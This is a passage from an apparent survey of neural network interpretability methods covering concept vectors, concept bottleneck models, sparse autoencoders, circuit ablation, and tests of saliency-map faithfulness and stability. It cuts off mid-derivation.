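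Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested how well people can read saliency maps. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. A network's accuracy on pictures without captions indicated how much it relied on the photograph. Fifty online workers looked at saliency maps from two of these networks and rated how important the photograph and the caption were. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

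Concept-based methods look at a network's activations and try to relate them to things people have words for.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested whether single units in a convolutional network detect nameable things. They assembled images with labels for about 1,200 objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. The procedure for each unit is:

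1. Run all the images through the network and find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Stretch the unit's activation map to the size of the image and keep the region above the threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the number of pixels in both the region and the concept's label by the number in either, counting over the whole dataset.

The unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio, called intersection over union, is above 0.04. This cut-off is stricter than it looks, because a unit that exceeds its threshold at 0.5% of positions can score at most about 0.1 for a concept that covers 5% of the pixels.

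The 2013 paper that named adversarial examples reported that random combinations of units were as meaningful as single units. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the activations of 256 units in one layer, making each new unit a random mixture of the old ones. Rotation loses no information, and a network that undoes it in the next layer gives identical outputs. Yet the number of distinct concepts detected by at least one unit fell by 80%. Single units therefore match concepts far more often than random directions do, although the network would be just as accurate without this match.

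However, a match between a unit and a concept is only a correlation. A unit can respond to every lamp in the dataset without affecting the predicted class.

### Testing a concept the user chooses

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the method that Kim and colleagues proposed, measures whether a concept affects a class score. Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes matter for the class "zebra". The user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side. For a zebra photograph x with activations a(x), the sensitivity to stripes is

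```
S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v
```

where h is the rest of the network, from that layer to the zebra score. A positive S(x) means that a small step towards "striped" raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive, so 80 out of 100 gives 0.8.

Any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even if the sets are meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and use a t-test to check whether the average concept score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a variant that compares the scores with those of vectors trained only on random pictures, and accepts a concept if p is below 0.01. In one layer, the original test rejected a high score for "dotted" in zebras. But the concept score doesn't measure how much a concept matters, because it only counts how often the concept's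 effect is positive. A concept that very slightly raises the network's zebra output for every zebra picture gets a perfect 1.

TCAV was informative about a network that grades diabetic eye disease and often mistook level 1 for level 2. It gave a high score at level 1 to a kind of aneurysm more typical of level 2, and the doctor the researchers consulted said she would want the model to give that feature less weight. In the caption experiment, TCAV scores also tracked what the networks relied on. The experiment doesn't compare TCAV fairly with saliency maps, because nobody asked the workers to interpret TCAV scores.

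Since S(x) is a derivative, it shares the plain gradient's problems with saturation and noise. Fel and colleagues add that the noise gets worse the further the layer is from the output.

### Finding concepts without labels

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of. CRAFT extracts them from the network. It starts with images that the network assigns to one class, including those it gets wrong, and cuts them into crops. The activations of n crops at a layer with p units form a table A with n rows and p columns. After a ReLU, no entry is negative. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates A as a product of two thin tables:

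```
minimise  ‖A − U·Wᵀ‖²   with every entry of U and W at least 0
```

Each of W's r columns is a direction in activation space that represents one concept, and U gives the amount of each concept in each crop. Because no entry can be negative, the factorization can only add concepts together to build each crop's activations. A person identifies a concept by looking at the crops that contain the most of it. If these crops seem to mix several concepts, CRAFT takes the top 10% of crops for that concept and repeats the factorization at an earlier layer. It can also use any attribution method to show where in an image a concept occurs.

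To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the class score. A concept's total Sobol index is the average variance in the score that remains with all the other multipliers fixed, divided by the full variance. If the score is the product of two multipliers, each concept has an index of 4/7. The indices add up to more than 1 because the interaction between the concepts counts towards both. Unlike TCAV, this measure accounts for large changes and their size.

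Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT helped people predict a classifier's output on new images after studying explained examples. On huskies and wolves, where the classifier had a bias to discover, accuracy in the last session was 95.5% with CRAFT, 84.1% with Grad-CAM and 62.9% without explanations. On fossil leaves, CRAFT's overall score was 15% above the baseline, barely ahead of the best attribution methods at 13%. On two species of fox, no method helped, and people did worse with CRAFT than without explanations. Other researchers have since used CRAFT to compare networks. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (Suwal, Clifford and colleagues, 2025), for example, found that concepts blurred together under heavy pruning.

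### Two assumptions and where they fail

TCAV and CRAFT treat a concept as a direction in activation space, which often works but has known exceptions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. No single direction means "one day later", because the step from Monday to Tuesday is almost opposite in direction to the step from Thursday to Friday.

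The other assumption is that the example images represent the concept and nothing else. Kim and colleagues trained a vector for "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. Pinstripes came first, presumably because the example CEOs wore suits. A high TCAV score for this vector could therefore reflect sensitivity to suits rather than to CEOs. Network Dissection has a related problem, since it gives a low score or the wrong name to a unit that detects something missing from the labelled dataset. In the first layer of one network, human raters accepted only 37% of the method's labels, compared with 82% of labels written by people, because the dataset had too few names for simple patterns of colour and texture.

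### Models that predict concepts first

No method can find a concept in a trained network that has not learned it. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained linear classifiers to predict bird attributes from the activations of an ordinary network, and the classifiers were wrong 9% of the time. A network trained to predict the attributes from the start was wrong 3% of the time.

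A concept bottleneck model is such a network. One part, g, predicts concepts from the input, and another part, f, predicts the class from those concepts alone. The training data must have labels for both. Koh and colleagues graded knee arthritis from X-rays using ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs, and identified 200 bird species using 112 attributes. They compared three ways of training:

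- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns from the true concept labels.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- **Joint:** g and f learn together, minimising the error on the class plus λ times the error on the concepts.

| Training | X-ray grade, root mean square error (scale 0 to 3) | Bird species, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
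| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck does not hurt performance on X-rays and lowers accuracy by a few points on birds. It lets a user correct a concept and see the prediction change. Replacing two of the ten predicted findings with their true values cut the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

The leakage objection is that the bottleneck carries information beyond the concepts. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained X-ray models with a single concept each. Predicting the grade from the true value of that concept gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, so the number meant to represent "bone spurs" must have contained other information about the grade. They recommended independent training.

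Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage doesn't require joint training. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a sequential model to tell odd from even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Neither concept was ever true, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The predicted probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how much the digit resembles a 4, so it carries some information about which digit it actually is. Neither adding unlabelled units to absorb the extra information nor removing correlations between the concepts stopped the leakage. Rounding the predictions to 0 or 1 helps, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that some leakage remains. Richer concept representations may make leakage worse, according to *There Was Never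 a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

Independent training would have closed this route, because f would have received only zeros. But it also limits f to the information in the labelled concepts, which is the basis of the main defence of leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage has to be inaccurate. With only 22 bird concepts, an independent model reached 47.6% accuracy, while a model with 500 additional unlabelled units reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost as well.

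Models of this kind often ignore a user's corrections, since they can get the same information from the unlabelled units. Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that penalises errors the model makes when given the true values of all the concepts. With this term, the model responded to corrections. For each species, an average of 4.3 of its five largest weights also matched those of the independent model, compared with 4.5 for two independent models trained from different random starts.

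This is good evidence that leakage doesn't necessarily make corrections useless. It is weaker evidence that the model is still interpretable, because about 26 points of accuracy came from information nobody has named. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial but argues that a model without leakage would explain no more and predict worse. The paper contains no argument against the concern that leaked information lets a model learn shortcuts.

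### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Labelled concepts only cover what people thought to label. A network may have learned thousands of other features, and they may not have a unit each. Superposition means representing more features than there are neurons by using overlapping directions. The standard illustration is a toy model by Elhage and colleagues, which Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also use. It squeezes M features f through N neurons x, with N smaller than M, and tries to recover them:

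```
x  = W·f
f′ = ReLU( Wᵀ·x + b )
```

Training minimises the squared difference between f and f′, with more weight on the more important features. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

The smallest case has two features and one neuron. The network can set x = f1 − f2 and read a positive x as the first feature and a negative x as the second. This recovers the features exactly if only one is active. If the features are 0.8 and 0.3, x is 0.5, and the network recovers 0.5 and 0. This error is called interference. When each feature is zero 90% of the time, both are active only 1% of the time. Reserving the neuron for one feature would lose the other 10% of the time, and the average squared error would be about ten times as large as when the features share the neuron. If both features are always active, sharing has no advantage.

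Superposition would explain why many neurons respond to unrelated things, though Bereska and colleagues note that such neurons can have other causes. Attackers may also be able to exploit interference, but the evidence is mixed.

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to undo superposition. It takes a layer's N activations x and rewrites them using a dictionary of D directions, where D is larger than N:

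```
z    = ReLU( W_enc·x + b )
x′   = z1·d1 + z2·d2 + … + zD·dD
loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ·( |z1| + … + |zD| )
```

The first term of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises every non-zero entry, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with a few directions. People or another language model then label each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The penalty on non-zero entries also makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate the strength of its features. For example, if the activations consist of a single unit-length direction with strength 0.8, the loss is lowest at 0.8 − λ/2. Some newer designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest entries instead of penalising them all.

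### Whether the features are faithful and useful

When applied to large models, sparse autoencoders produce features that people can label. Bereska and colleagues cite millions of features extracted from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and similar results for OpenAI's GPT-4. They also cite experiments in which strengthening or weakening a feature changed a model's behaviour predictably, which is evidence that some features have the effects their labels suggest.

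However, the autoencoder's reconstruction is incomplete, so an explanation based on its features omits something the model uses. In 2024, OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstruction, and the model then performed like one trained with about a tenth as much computation.

Autoencoder features mostly compared poorly with simpler tools in studies from 2025. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained classifiers on 113 datasets under difficult conditions, such as scarce data or wrong labels. Adding autoencoder features gave no consistent advantage over classifiers that used raw activations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that a plain linear classifier detected harmful requests better than one built on autoencoder features, especially on unfamiliar kinds of request, so the team gave autoencoders lower priority. In *AxBench*,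 Wu, Arora and colleagues reported that prompting steered a model's output better than autoencoder features did.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) questions whether the features that sparse autoencoders find are real. Autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard tests of interpretability, classification and editing. On artificial data with known features, the trained autoencoders recovered only a small fraction of those features, even though they reconstructed most of the activations' variance. High scores on the standard tests are therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a network uses.

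These results make sparse autoencoders a reasonable way to look for concepts nobody thought to label, as long as someone checks each finding separately. If the user already has a concept and examples of it, a linear classifier on the raw activations, as in TCAV, is the better starting point.

### Circuits and ablation

A feature is only one step in a computation. A circuit is a small set of internal components and connections that is enough to produce a network's behaviour on a given task. The components can be neurons, attention heads or autoencoder features.

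Researchers check a proposed circuit by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with something uninformative and measuring the effect. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output, or its output on a different input. Zero is the simplest choice, but it can produce activations that the later layers never encountered in training, so the measured effect may be weak evidence of the component's role.

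In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave a drink to". The right answer is the name that appears only once. They proposed a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and replaced the outputs of the other heads with averages over similar sentences. The model's preference for the right name, measured as the difference between the two names' logits, was then 87% of its original size.

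This test shows that the circuit is nearly sufficient. Ablating one component while leaving the rest intact tests whether that component is necessary, but the results can mislead. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that copy the right name to the output, performance hardly fell, because other heads copied the name instead. An ablation with little effect therefore doesn't prove that the component was doing nothing. Finding the circuit for this one narrow task also took a great deal of manual work, which is one reason for training transformers in which most weights are zero.

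## How the faithfulness of an explanation is tested

People can judge an explanation's plausibility, which is how well it fits what they expect, by looking at it. They can't judge its faithfulness that way, because faithfulness depends on what the network computes. Suppose many of the horse photographs in a training set have a photographer's watermark in one corner, and hardly any other photographs do. A network may then learn to output "horse" mainly because of the watermark. If it does, a faithful saliency map for one of these photographs is bright over the corner and dim over the horse, which looks wrong to anyone who expects the network to use the animal. A map that outlines the horse looks right but hides the network's reliance on the watermark.

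Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. Deng and colleagues conclude that no existing test is widely accepted as objective, and that different tests often lead to very different conclusions.

### Removing pixels and measuring the effect

Ablation tests a circuit by removing parts of the network. The most common tests of a saliency map remove parts of the image instead, on the assumption that the output should depend most on the pixels with the highest scores. The deletion test works as follows:

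1. Sort the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the first batch with a neutral value, usually zero, and record the probability of the class.
3. Continue until no pixels are left, and compute the area under the curve of recorded probabilities.

In the deletion test, a small area under the probability curve is good because it means that the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area is good. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, changed 448 pixels at a time, which takes 112 steps for a 224-by-224 image.

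The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop in probability from its starting value. If the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the drops are 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, and the AOPC is 0.475. The average probability, which is a rough version of the deletion score, is 0.425. The two averages always add up to the starting probability, here 0.9, so they rank competing maps for a single image in the same order.

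Nourelahi and colleagues identify two assumptions behind deletion and insertion. The first is that each pixel matters independently of the others, which fails if a network needs only one of a car's two wheels. The second is that a zero pixel can reasonably stand in for a missing one. A photograph full of blank holes is unlike anything in the training set, so the probability may fall because of the holes themselves. Zero pixels can also add meaning to an image, for example by looking like darkness in a picture of a matchstick.

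Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019 so that the network is tested on the same kind of altered images it was trained on. The experimenter computes a map for every training and test image, blanks out, for example, the top 10% of pixels in each, trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Each additional percentage requires another training run. If accuracy falls further than it does after removing the same number of random pixels, the maps found pixels that carry information about the class.

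However, ROAR measures the accuracy of the new network, not the one being explained. In the watermark example, faithful maps would lead ROAR to blank out the watermark. The new network could learn to recognise horses instead, so accuracy would hardly fall and the faithful maps would get a bad score. ROAR therefore assumes that the rest of the image has no substitute for what was removed. It also takes a lot of computation, which is why Nourelahi and colleagues left it out of their comparison of nine methods on twelve networks.

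ROAD (remove and debias) replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removal harder to detect. It then measures the original network's accuracy without retraining. This replacement also reduces a problem with constant-colour removal, where the shape of the blank area can reveal the class, as when the removed pixels form the outline of a horse.

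ROAD assumes that the filled-in image is close enough to an ordinary photograph for the network to respond normally. This is more plausible for scattered pixels than for a large region, which turns into a smooth blur. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes the mismatch between altered images and training images as a fundamental limitation of faithfulness tests. It also reports that Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong attribution, outperformed leading methods on existing metrics. Fake-CAM gives the full score to every position except one corner. It does well on tests that multiply the image by the map and check whether the network stays confident, because the multiplication leaves the image almost intact.

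### Comparing a map with a known answer

The pointing game tests a map without altering the image. A person draws a box around the main object, and the map passes if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box. A stricter version, weakly supervised localization, compares that box with one drawn around the map's highest-scoring region. The map passes if the intersection over union of the two boxes exceeds 0.5.

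Both tests assume that the network uses the object's own pixels to recognise it. In the watermark example, the faithful map fails the pointing game while the misleading one passes. Photographers also tend to put the subject in the middle, so a map can score well without using any information from the network. Nourelahi and colleagues cite a finding that a Gaussian blob, which uses no such information, reaches about 52% localization accuracy on ImageNet. They therefore excluded images whose bounding box covered more than half the picture.

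It is better to build images for which the experimenter knows the right map. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to pictures of handwritten digits. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition, each to 99% accuracy. Because the digit and the addition were independent, a network could reach this accuracy only by using the one it was trained to name. In another task, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first determined the label. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both gave accurate maps on these tasks, although Yona and Greenfeld judged this from example maps. The photograph task is also less conclusive because the network was right only about 77% of the time.

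Tests with planted answers have limits too. A method that works on a rectangle next to a digit may not work on an ordinary photograph, where the evidence is more spread out. The right scores also depend on what the method is meant to measure. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that true gradients are the wrong standard for methods that divide up the output. For example, in the saturated function used earlier to compare attribution methods, the correct gradient is 0 for both features, but each feature's share of the output is 1/2.

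### Randomizing the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a more modest requirement, that a map explaining what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They noticed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures much like some saliency maps, so a person could easily mistake one for an explanation.

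The first test progressively randomizes the network's weights, starting with the layer nearest the output, and compares the map with the original after each layer. A variant randomizes only one layer at a time and leaves the others unchanged. The second test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorized over 95% of them. This network has learned nothing general about the classes, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

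The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. On a photograph of a bird, the bird was still visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the rank correlation between the absolute scores stayed high. But the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so some of the picture appears in their maps whatever the network does.

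Yona and Greenfeld object that the outcome of comparing trained and untrained networks depends on the task. In a picture that contains only a digit, the digit is the right thing to highlight, and an untrained network may highlight it too because its layers already respond to strokes, so the two maps look alike even if the method is sound. On their constructed tasks, the maps from trained and random networks differed clearly, and guided backpropagation passed the test. This result seems to conflict with the proof by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation only recovers the input image, but Adebayo and colleagues note that the proof assumes conditions such as random Gaussian weights, so it may not apply to a trained network.

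Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the way the test measures similarity. One of its measures is the structural similarity index, which compares two maps patch by patch. For patches A and B it is

```
[ (2·μA·μB + C1) / (μA² + μB² + C1) ] · [ (2·σAB + C2) / (σA² + σB² + C2) ]
```

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σAB the covariance of the two patches, and C1 and C2 small constants. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the index. Noise thus gets almost the best possible score, although it explains nothing. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, so the plain gradient's success may partly reflect its speckle.

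They also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay the same after randomization. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output whatever the upper layers' weights are, so its score should be near zero before and after randomization. When they randomized everything above layer 12 of a standard image network, the lake, grass and skin in their test pictures stayed dim in the LRP maps. In ResNet-34, whose skip connections copy activations past each block, randomizing a single layer left the 1,000 class scores strongly correlated with the originals, so the explanation should have changed little too.

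This argument covers partial randomization but doesn't fully account for a map that stays the same when every layer is random. Yona and Greenfeld's point about the task is a better defence of such a map. Both papers accept that a useful map must depend on the model. Failing the test is therefore a reason to look further, for instance on a task with a planted answer, and passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two repairs to the test. One averages over repeated samples to reduce the effect of noise. The other replaces the similarity comparison with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes when all the weights are random.

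### How far the metrics agree

Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlations were below 0.5 even between methods that people treat as interchangeable. Before interpreting a disagreement between two methods, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both explain the same output, score features of the same size and treat missing features alike. Faithfulness tests also give conflicting results about which method is better.

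Methods that fail the randomization tests can do very well on other metrics, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Binder and colleagues found the same when they replaced patches of the image with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients by a wide margin, though the order was reversed in the randomization tests.

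*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison, applying 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics to photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness. The table shows how eight of the methods ranked among the 17 on four of these metrics, using three image datasets and three networks per dataset. Infidelity, in the last column, is the average squared error when the attribution map is used to predict how much random changes to the input will change the output.

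| Method | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 15 | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Gradient times input | 8 | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 10 | 8 | 17 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 10 | 16 |
| LRP | 14 | 11 | 16 | 15 |
| Transformer relevance propagation | 4 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

Guided backpropagation ranked last on ROAD but third on infidelity. Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, did best overall on faithfulness and stability, but no method ranked high on every measure.

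Klein and colleagues also tested whether the metrics gave a method more similar ranks than chance would produce. Across faithfulness, stability and complexity metrics, they did so in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and a SHAP version of DeepLIFT, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and one class activation method. The rankings changed a lot between photographs and point clouds, but little between datasets or architectures of the same kind.

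One recommendation is to use many metrics and report the spread of each method's ranks along with the average. This protects against choosing a metric that happens to favour one method, but not against an error that the metrics share. Most faithfulness metrics alter the input in some way, so they could all mislead for the same reason.

Nourelahi and colleagues measured how well the metrics agree. The pointing game and weakly supervised localization had a rank correlation of 0.82, as expected of two tests that share an assumption. Their correlations with insertion and deletion were between −0.10 and 0.18. Insertion and deletion scores had a correlation of 0.86, which means the two metrics disagree, since a good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. The comparison pooled ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so much of this disagreement probably comes from differences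 between the networks.

Faithfulness criteria can conflict even without noise or unusual networks. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines cases in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency is the drop in the network's score when only the selected features are kept, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when only those features are removed, so higher is better.

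Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. Suppose the score for "car" is 0.7 if at least one of two wheels is visible, plus 0.3 if the number plate is visible. All three are visible, and an explanation may select one of them. Selecting a wheel gives a sufficiency of 0.3 and a comprehensiveness of 0, because the other wheel keeps the score at 1 when the selected one is removed. Selecting the plate gives 0.7 and 0.3. The wheel has the better (lower) sufficiency, and the plate has the better (higher) comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, so the user has to decide whether it matters more that the selected part preserves the score by itself or that removing it lowers the score.

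Explanations that language models write in words have the same problem. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two yes-or-no tests of faithfulness to explanations from four models on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions. The tests disagreed on 48% of cases on average (ranging from 36% to 54%), close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

### Sparse maps

People often prefer a saliency map with a few bright areas to one that is speckled all over. The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income, can measure this. Suwal and colleagues apply it to the absolute scores of a map's d pixels, sorted from smallest to largest:

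```
G = 1 − 2 · Σ_k  [ φ(k) / (sum of all φ) ] · [ (d − k + 0.5) / d ]
```

Here φ(k) is the k-th smallest score. If four pixels have scores 0, 0, 0 and 1, only the last one contributes to the sum. Its share of the total is 1 and its factor is 0.5/4 = 0.125, so G = 1 − 2 · 0.125 = 0.75. If all four scores are equal, each has a share of 1/4. The factors are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, which add up to 2, so the sum is 0.5 and G = 0. The highest possible value is 1 − 1/d, which is 0.75 for four pixels and almost 1 for a photograph.

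The Gini index is calculated from the map alone, without reference to the network. A map that puts its whole score on one randomly chosen pixel therefore has the highest possible Gini index, whether or not the network uses that pixel. If a network recognises a leopard by a texture that covers half the picture, a faithful map is spread over that whole area and has a lower Gini index than the one-pixel map.

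On photographs, Klein and colleagues ranked LRP first of 17 methods on all three of their complexity metrics, which favour maps that concentrate their scores. But it came eleventh or lower on ten of their eleven faithfulness metrics. They think LRP selects so few pixels that it leaves out important ones.

A sparse map is also not always easier to read. Shuffling a map's pixels doesn't change its Gini index, so a compact patch over a dog's head gets the same value as the same scores scattered across the image. Klein and colleagues found the same weakness in their complexity metrics, which treat each pixel separately and rated the smooth maps from Grad-CAM as more complex than maps that look much noisier.

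### Comparing explanations from two models

Most of these tests were designed to compare several maps of one network. Studies of pruning or adversarial training need to compare maps from different networks, and the scores can then differ even if the maps are equally good.

Suppose one network gives the right class a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.5, and both probabilities fall steadily to zero as the same pixels are removed. The deletion scores are 0.45 and 0.25. Lower is better for deletion, so the less confident network appears to have the better explanation. The insertion scores are also 0.45 and 0.25, but higher is better for insertion, so the more confident network appears to have the better one. Nourelahi and colleagues found that both scores correlate with confidence in real networks and advise against using them to compare models whose confidence differs.

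Dividing each curve by its starting value removes this difference, but networks also vary in how they respond to missing pixels. If a network's prediction stays the same when a third of the image is grey, its deletion curve falls slowly for any map, including a faithful one. A useful control is to delete pixels in random order and measure how much faster the same network's probability falls when they are deleted in the map's order. This control is imperfect because random deletion leaves scattered holes, while following the map often removes a whole region.

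Suwal and colleagues compared pruned networks using ROAD, which measured accuracy instead of confidence. All their networks started with similar accuracy, between 83.1% and 85.6%. But the comparison couldn't control for how the networks respond to filled-in pixels, which pruning and further training may have changed. A steeper curve could come from that change as well as from a more faithful map.

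Retraining doesn't solve the problem, because applying ROAR to a pruned network means pruning and training a new network on the altered images. The result then depends on how well that whole procedure works when information is missing. Localization scores don't depend directly on confidence, but they can be higher for a network that relies on the object than for one that relies on the background, even when both networks' maps are faithful.

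### Whether explanations help people

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether people can use it. Someone who has studied faithful maps of the horse classifier should be able to predict that it might classify a picture of a cat with the watermark as "horse". A map that outlines the horse doesn't help them predict this, however convincing it looks. CRAFT was tested this way on huskies and wolves.

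*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares this practical usefulness with the automatic scores on three datasets. Deletion, insertion and a third metric, μFidelity, all poorly predicted which attribution methods helped people. On the ImageNet task, people shown explanations from any of the attribution methods did no better than people shown none. The regions that the maps highlighted for the two classes also looked more alike on ImageNet than on the other two datasets. This may be why the explanations didn't help, since knowing which regions mattered to the network is little use if they look the same to a person for both classes. With only three datasets, though, other differences between the tasks could explain the result.

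Correcting a model is harder than predicting it, because a person first has to notice that something is wrong. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues found that attributions could reveal a network's reliance on image backgrounds. But in the paper's human study, people failed to identify defective models from the attributions and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

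A poor result in a human study doesn't prove that an attribution map is unfaithful, since a faithful map can be hard to read. Automatic scores can't replace human studies, because they poorly predict how useful a map is. Nourelahi and colleagues consider human performance on a real task one of the most objective measures available, but a study for every combination of training method, architecture and attribution method would have cost them too much.

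## How stable explanations are when the input or the model changes slightly

A faithful map describes what the network uses for one image, but people usually want to rely on it for similar images too. A doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy would be alarmed if the map for a nearly identical scan, with the same diagnosis, highlighted a different area.

Adversarial robustness concerns the prediction and explanation stability concerns the map, and a network can have either one without the other. A linear model's saliency map never changes, yet the one-step attack can make almost all its predictions wrong, as it did with MNIST digits. The opposite case needs only two features:

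```
S(x1, x2) = max(x1, x2),    predict "yes" if S > 0.5
```

At (1, 0.98) the gradient is (1, 0), so the map shows only the first feature. At (0.98, 1) it is (0, 1), so the map shows only the second. The score is 1 at both points, and no change of less than 0.5 per feature alters the prediction.

### The first demonstrations

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, found the same effect in photographs. They took 512 images that a small ImageNet classifier labelled correctly, and searched for changes of at most 8 brightness steps (out of 255) that altered the map as much as possible but kept the label. The network's confidence hardly changed, but the bright areas moved to places that a person would not consider important. In the map for a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved to a cloud above the truck. The gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients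 were all vulnerable, though Integrated Gradients was the least vulnerable.

Random noise that raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 left the maps before and after sharing fewer than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels. This low overlap overstates the change, because the overall shape of the maps stayed much the same. A neighbouring pixel can replace another in the top 1,000 without visibly shifting the bright area.

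Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that a small change to an image can also produce a chosen explanation map. They tested six attribution methods, including LRP and guided backpropagation, on 100 ImageNet images each. In one example, the map for an altered picture of a dog closely resembled the map for a picture of a cat. Every image kept its predicted class, and the network's output typically changed by only about 0.001. They found comparable results with three other architectures.

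SHAP, which doesn't need gradients, is also sensitive to changes in its input. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes a study in which Pawlicki shuffled feature values, replaced them with the median, or added Gaussian noise. Shuffling affected the SHAP scores more than the other two changes did, and stability varied between datasets.

### Why curvature makes maps unstable

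A gradient map changes quickly where the network's score curves sharply. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a bound for the simplest nonlinear model, S(x) = H(w·x), where H is a smooth activation function:

```
∇S(x) = H′(w·x) · w

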